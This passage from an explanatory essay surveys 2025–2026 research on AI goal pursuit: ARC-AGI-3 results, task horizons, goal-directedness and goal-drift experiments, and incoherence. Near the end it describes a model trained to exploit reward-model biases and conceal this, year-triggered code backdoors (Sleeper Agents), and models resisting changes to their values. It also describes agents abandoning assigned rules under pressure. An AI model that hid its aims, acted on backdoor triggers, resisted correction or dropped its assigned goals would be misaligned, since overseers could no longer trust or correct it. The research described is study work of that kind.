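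The original definition is very demanding, because an agent that always fails at even one kind of goal doesn't meet it. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and tested ones that failed completely at some goals. The models they recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate on average, and the error was smaller when the agents could usually achieve longer goals, falling at about the rate the theorem predicts. This suggests that the link between competence and knowledge doesn't depend on the strict definition, at least in small environments.

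The theorem only assumes general competence, and it shows that an agent contains the information in a world model, not that it uses the model to plan. But it does imply that computational universality alone is not enough for general goal pursuit. Suppose two warehouses look identical, but the door to room 12 opens on 20% of pushes in one and 80% in the other. A robot with the same program and no experience of either warehouse would make the same first choices in both, so the examiner would recover the same probability. With δ = 0.2 and goals of up to 51 steps, the value recovered from a robot that met the standard would be within 0.09 of the truth, and no number is that close to both 0.2 and 0.8. However powerful its computer, the robot must fall short of the standard in at least one warehouse until it learns how often the door opens.

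## What experiments on AI agents show

Richens and colleagues' theorem describes what an agent must know if it succeeds at many goals, but not how many goals existing agents can achieve or how reliably. Since 2025, researchers have measured this, mostly with language models that receive a goal in words and act through tools. They have also tested whether such agents try as hard as they can, whether they keep to the goal, and what happens when training gives a model a goal directly. The models improve so quickly that most results from 2025 are now out of date.

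### Working out the aim of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and avoided similarities with existing games. They accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries, and a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it without having seen it before.

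The score depends on efficiency. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, then

level score = (h / a)², with h / a capped at 1.15.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes only 1/15 of the total. The testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. An agent that completes only the first level of every game, just before the cutoff, gets about 0.04 / 15, or 0.27%. This scoring rule gives a definite meaning to "effectively", which Shapira's definition of goal-completeness left vague.

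When the benchmark appeared, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. An agent would get about the same scores for slowly completing a few opening levels, which are meant to be easy. In May, the newest models still scored under 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark.

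| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's results list gives the higher scores for the two November models, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported their standard scores that month. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted setup to reach 100%.

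In the standard setup, every model gets the same simple interface and has to write down any information it will need on the next turn. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condense the record when it gets long. OpenAI had found in July that these two settings tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it kept its reasoning.

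The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and slightly behind it on the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing the era of artificial general intelligence based on the 99.9% score. But the 62.7% score on the standard setup was also more than a hundred times the best score in March, so memory features explain only part of the rise.

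### What universality explains about these scores

Universality explains neither the failure in March nor the success in the autumn. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already run any program when connected to a suitable loop, and networks with random weights can too. The models that scored under 1% already had this kind of computing power. Between March and September, developers trained better models and improved how they keep track of what they have learned, and universality theorems don't address either change.

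The agent that scored 99.9% may not have been universal in the setup it used. If the condensed record works like a summary, Cui and colleagues' analysis implies that the system had only a fixed amount of memory, which was enough for these games.

The successful agents learned how each game works. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the position of objects, the effect of each control and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it met a maze with guards and patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what it saw. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem that competence at many goals requires a model of the environment. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on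 average, which it couldn't have done by trying things at random.

Good design can partly make up for a weaker model. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built an agent from an open Chinese model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable programs. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of this year's competition. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

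But such designs may not transfer to other tasks. The foundation hired researchers to build aids for three of the public games, then tried them on the others. With one aid, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation also suspects that the leading models mastered its two earlier benchmarks partly by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. It therefore keeps most ARC-AGI-3 games private and makes them unlike the public ones, so that the test is harder to practise for. Still, no one can tell from a score alone how much a model has practised on similar games.

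These results are the best evidence so far for "one agent for all goals", because a single model with a single prompt achieved the aims of many games it had never seen. However, the prompt supplies the highest goal. It begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the agent has to find out what winning involves. The foundation calls this ability "goal-setting", but the agent is discovering an aim that a designer built into the game, not acquiring a final goal of its own.

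The games also cover only a small range of goals. ARC Prize notes that they have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. A person can usually finish a game within twenty minutes.

### How long a task agents can finish

Many goals take hours or days. A common measure of progress on these is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Kwa and colleagues that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was around one hour in spring 2025. If the trend continued, three more doublings would have brought it to about eight hours by December 2026, though this is an extrapolation and not a measurement of current models.

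Succeeding half the time is a low standard for goal pursuit. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If its time horizon is H, its chance of finishing a task of length T is

2^(−T / H).

An agent with an eight-hour horizon could then do tasks of about 2 hours and 35 minutes with 80% reliability, but only seven-minute tasks with 99% reliability. The seven-minute figure is more relevant for a robot that has to deliver a box correctly 99 times out of 100.

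In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and runs can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model's context window filling up. If the two are unrelated, the unlimited memory that universality proofs require would not have prevented the breakdowns.

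The newest evidence on long tasks is from November 2026. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build browser games from an empty folder, using a written specification and some reference images. The 108 tasks covered 14 genres, and the agents had to design the code, find or generate the 3D models, and test the result. The four AI models tested were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours and between 692 and 1,067 tool calls, depending on the model. The longest run made 14,407 calls to its model.

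Working for hours doesn't guarantee a good result. The best model met the equivalent of 64.7% of the functional requirements. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 tied on this measure, but GPT-6 Astra scored more than twice as high when human players compared the models' games blind. Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends on whether its goal is to meet the written requirements or to make a game people want to play, and the requirements can't fully express the second goal.

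### Does an agent use the ability it has?

An agent can fail because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

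A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Randomly chosen blocks give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it builds towers of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

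Everitt and colleagues first tested each of a model's abilities alone to find the best result those abilities allow. In the tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. They asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated thousands of towers built by someone who made mistakes of the same size but always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the environment replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

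The experiments tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, even on tasks with no more than five blocks. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. OpenAI's GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a configuration it was given, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan.

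Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of its ability.

The models ranked similarly across tasks, including one in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed halfway and the model could either start again or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model, not only of the task. A goal-directed model is disposed to use the abilities it has, and no universality theorem covers that disposition. The result matters for the reading on which one agent pursues all goals, because such an agent must use its skill on whatever goal it receives.

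A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals instead. Everitt and colleagues measured only effort towards the goal in the prompt, so they can't distinguish a model with little drive from one that is pursuing another goal. They also assume that a model tries its hardest on the small tests. If it doesn't, they would underestimate its ability.

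*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents in altered environments and also uses probes, small programs used to estimate an agent's beliefs and plans from the numbers inside its network. If a robot drives away from room 12, a probe might show whether it was wrong about where the room was or knew the way and went elsewhere.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much reasoning effort can matter for current models. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with its reasoning set to low and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored 98.0% at low and 98.6% at the maximum. More reasoning made a large difference only when the model had to manage its own notes. Because the model's ability differs so much between the two setups, any calculation of its goal-directedness would have to specify which one defines its ability.

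### Keeping to an assigned goal

A robot has a different fault if it sets off for room 12 but ends up serving whichever person talks to it most. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift. They put a language model in charge of a simulated investment fund and told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each trading quarter, the model received prices and could buy and sell shares. In some runs, it also received news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy investors, which promoted the opposite goal without ordering the model to adopt it.

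The drift score compares investments with and without this pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without the pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2. The researchers ran each test with 20 different random settings on four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift by the end ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for maximising profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for minimising emissions. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. The pressure worked best when it appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest. For instance, an email arguing that higher profits would help pension funds was more effective than a blunt demand for profits.

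In a harder test, the models had to make profits first, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then recognise when to switch. The longer they had spent making profits, the worse most of them did afterwards. They also failed more often by keeping the old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong shares after the switch, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters, though it sometimes kept a few of the old ones.

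To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they instead filled the record with nonsense replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, not just forgetting a distant instruction. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it is plausible but not established.

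Menon and colleagues repeated the original test in 2026 with seven newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Over 30 quarters under pressure, the models hardly drifted from their assigned goal. But when they took over an account that GPT-4o mini had already managed contrary to the goal, several continued to do the same. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal in this test, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version with a change of goal. Some of the others correctly stated the goal and bought suitable shares with new money, but didn't sell the unsuitable ones.

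In another of their tests, some models kept pursuing an old goal for too long. Each model pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to specify emissions instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept maximising profits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. A robot with this fault would keep going to room 12 after the operator had typed 14. A single agent for all goals therefore has to ignore pressure to abandon a goal but give it up when the person in charge changes it, and these two abilities can conflict.

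The values a model learns in training also affect which instructions it keeps following. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on twelve tasks in a row, with a rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule was to skip a repeated security check to make the program faster, while comments in the code gave arguments against doing so. Under this rule, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in no runs at the start but in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it broke the rule far less often.

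The pattern varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave way to arguments for privacy, but xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was more easily persuaded to give up privacy. Some violations that occurred without any pressure seem to have been mistakes, because a second model checking for deliberate violations did not find them.

Whether all of this is drift is also debatable. According to some of the comments, auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law, and an employee who read this might reasonably suspect that the earlier instruction was out of date. The experiment shows that anyone who can edit the code can change what the agent does, but the agent may be judging what its employer would now want rather than losing track of its goal.

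Under ordinary conditions, current agents seem to keep pursuing their goal for much longer. Bai and colleagues examined the logs of their game-building agents and found that the agents rarely lost track of the goal, even though many builds took hours. However, nobody was trying to distract those agents, and the goal never changed. The 2026 results are good evidence that agents can persist with a given goal, but the conditions under which they stop are still poorly understood.

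### Inconsistent mistakes and consistent preferences

When an agent does fail, its failures might have a common aim, or they might have none. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish these cases by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes at random. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

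incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The table applies this to three robots that should stop at the door of room 12.

| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 metres too far | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 metres too far or 6 metres short, equally often | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| 2 metres or 10 metres too far, equally often | 36 | 16 | 0.31 |

The two robots' total errors are the same size, but the first behaves as if it were heading for a different door, while the second just seems erratic.

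Hägele and colleagues report that across all the tasks and leading models they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that larger scale alone probably won't eliminate incoherence. If they are right, an advanced AI may be more likely to cause harm through erratic behaviour, like an industrial accident, than by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended.

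That inference faces three objections. First, incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose training reduces a model's bias² from 90 to 1 and its variance from 10 to 4. Its incoherence rises from 10% to 80%, although the model has become both more accurate and less erratic. A rise in incoherence can therefore mean only that training removes consistent errors faster than random ones.

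Second, a consistent mistake need not reflect a goal. A robot with a badly calibrated wheel may always stop 6 metres too far, but if someone puts a pallet in its path, it won't find another way to the same spot. Third, a steady goal can produce varied results. Suppose a robot always heads for the charger, and someone moves the charger to a random place each morning. If researchers measure the robot's error as its distance from room 12, the error will vary widely and look incoherent, even though the robot has pursued one goal throughout. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to propose a goal and then change the environment, as they do in tests of goal pursuit.

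An earlier study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025), found instead that more capable language models gave more consistent answers when asked which of two outcomes they preferred. Mazeika and colleagues tested many pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. They concluded that such models form values that their developers did not explicitly program.

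This finding is not trivial in the way that "every policy maximises some utility function" is, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance and a model could easily fail. If a model chose between ten outcomes by tossing a coin for each of the 45 pairs, the chance that its choices would fit any ranking is

10! / 2^45,

or about one in ten million.

But consistent answers don't by themselves show that a model pursues goals. A model could produce a perfectly consistent ranking by always picking the outcome with the longer description, or by repeating a ranking common in its training text. A forced choice can also make a model appear to prefer one of two outcomes it would otherwise treat as equal. Most importantly, a model may not act on the preferences it states. A robot might consistently say that it prefers room 12 to room 14 and still do nothing to get to room 12.

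The two studies are compatible, since one examined answers about hypothetical outcomes and the other examined errors in tasks. A model could state consistent preferences and still act inconsistently, as people sometimes do. Saebo and colleagues' coding experiment offers some evidence that learned values affect conduct, because the agents broke rules more readily to protect security and privacy than to compromise them. But developers probably meant to instil those values.

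All this evidence is about whether a particular system will acquire a goal nobody chose. *Utility Engineering* makes it more plausible that training gives models stable preferences, but Hägele and colleagues' findings make it less plausible that most failures come from models pursuing those preferences. Neither result depends on how many goals a universal system could have.

### Goals that researchers train into a model

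In the experiments on drift, the goal came from a prompt. Researchers can also train a goal into a model, which is closer to what the orthogonality thesis is about. Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would seek high ratings from reward models even when users didn't want the result.

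Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers and to avoid admitting this. The model also exploited biases that it had read about but had never been trained to exploit. Separate habits would not have produced this result, which suggests that the model had learned something like a general aim and combined it with its knowledge of what reward models supposedly liked.

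Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages. This suggests that a trained-in goal can be hard to detect from conversation alone, although the researchers had deliberately trained this model to hide its goal.

Other experiments have instilled different tendencies. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, but a response to a trigger is weaker evidence of a goal than Marks and colleagues' result, because the model didn't have to find new means to the same end. The game-playing agent that went right instead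 of seeking the coin shows that training can also instil a tendency by accident.

Ordinary training may also produce such tendencies. As Arike and colleagues note, Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. This is closer to a goal that persists despite obstacles, since the obstacle here is the training itself.

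These experiments support the one-agent-per-goal reading of the orthogonality thesis. Each shows that a capable model can have some unusual aim or habit without losing its general abilities. But the researchers tested only a few aims, which they chose because they are easy to describe and check. A model trained to pursue high ratings can achieve its aim within a single answer. It doesn't have to earn money, get past a locked door or keep a plan going for a month, so the experiments reveal little about how well a trained-in goal would persist through a long task.

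In a better test, researchers would select many goals by a fixed procedure, so that they couldn't favour convenient ones. They would train a separate copy of the same model on each goal, check whether it found new ways to reach the goal when they blocked the familiar ones, and measure how much of its general ability it lost. If strange goals were as easy to instil and as stable as ordinary ones, that would support Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which holds that an unusual goal adds no extra difficulty. If some goals repeatedly faded or turned into others, that would support Christiano's suspicion that only certain goals are stable in agents that people can build.
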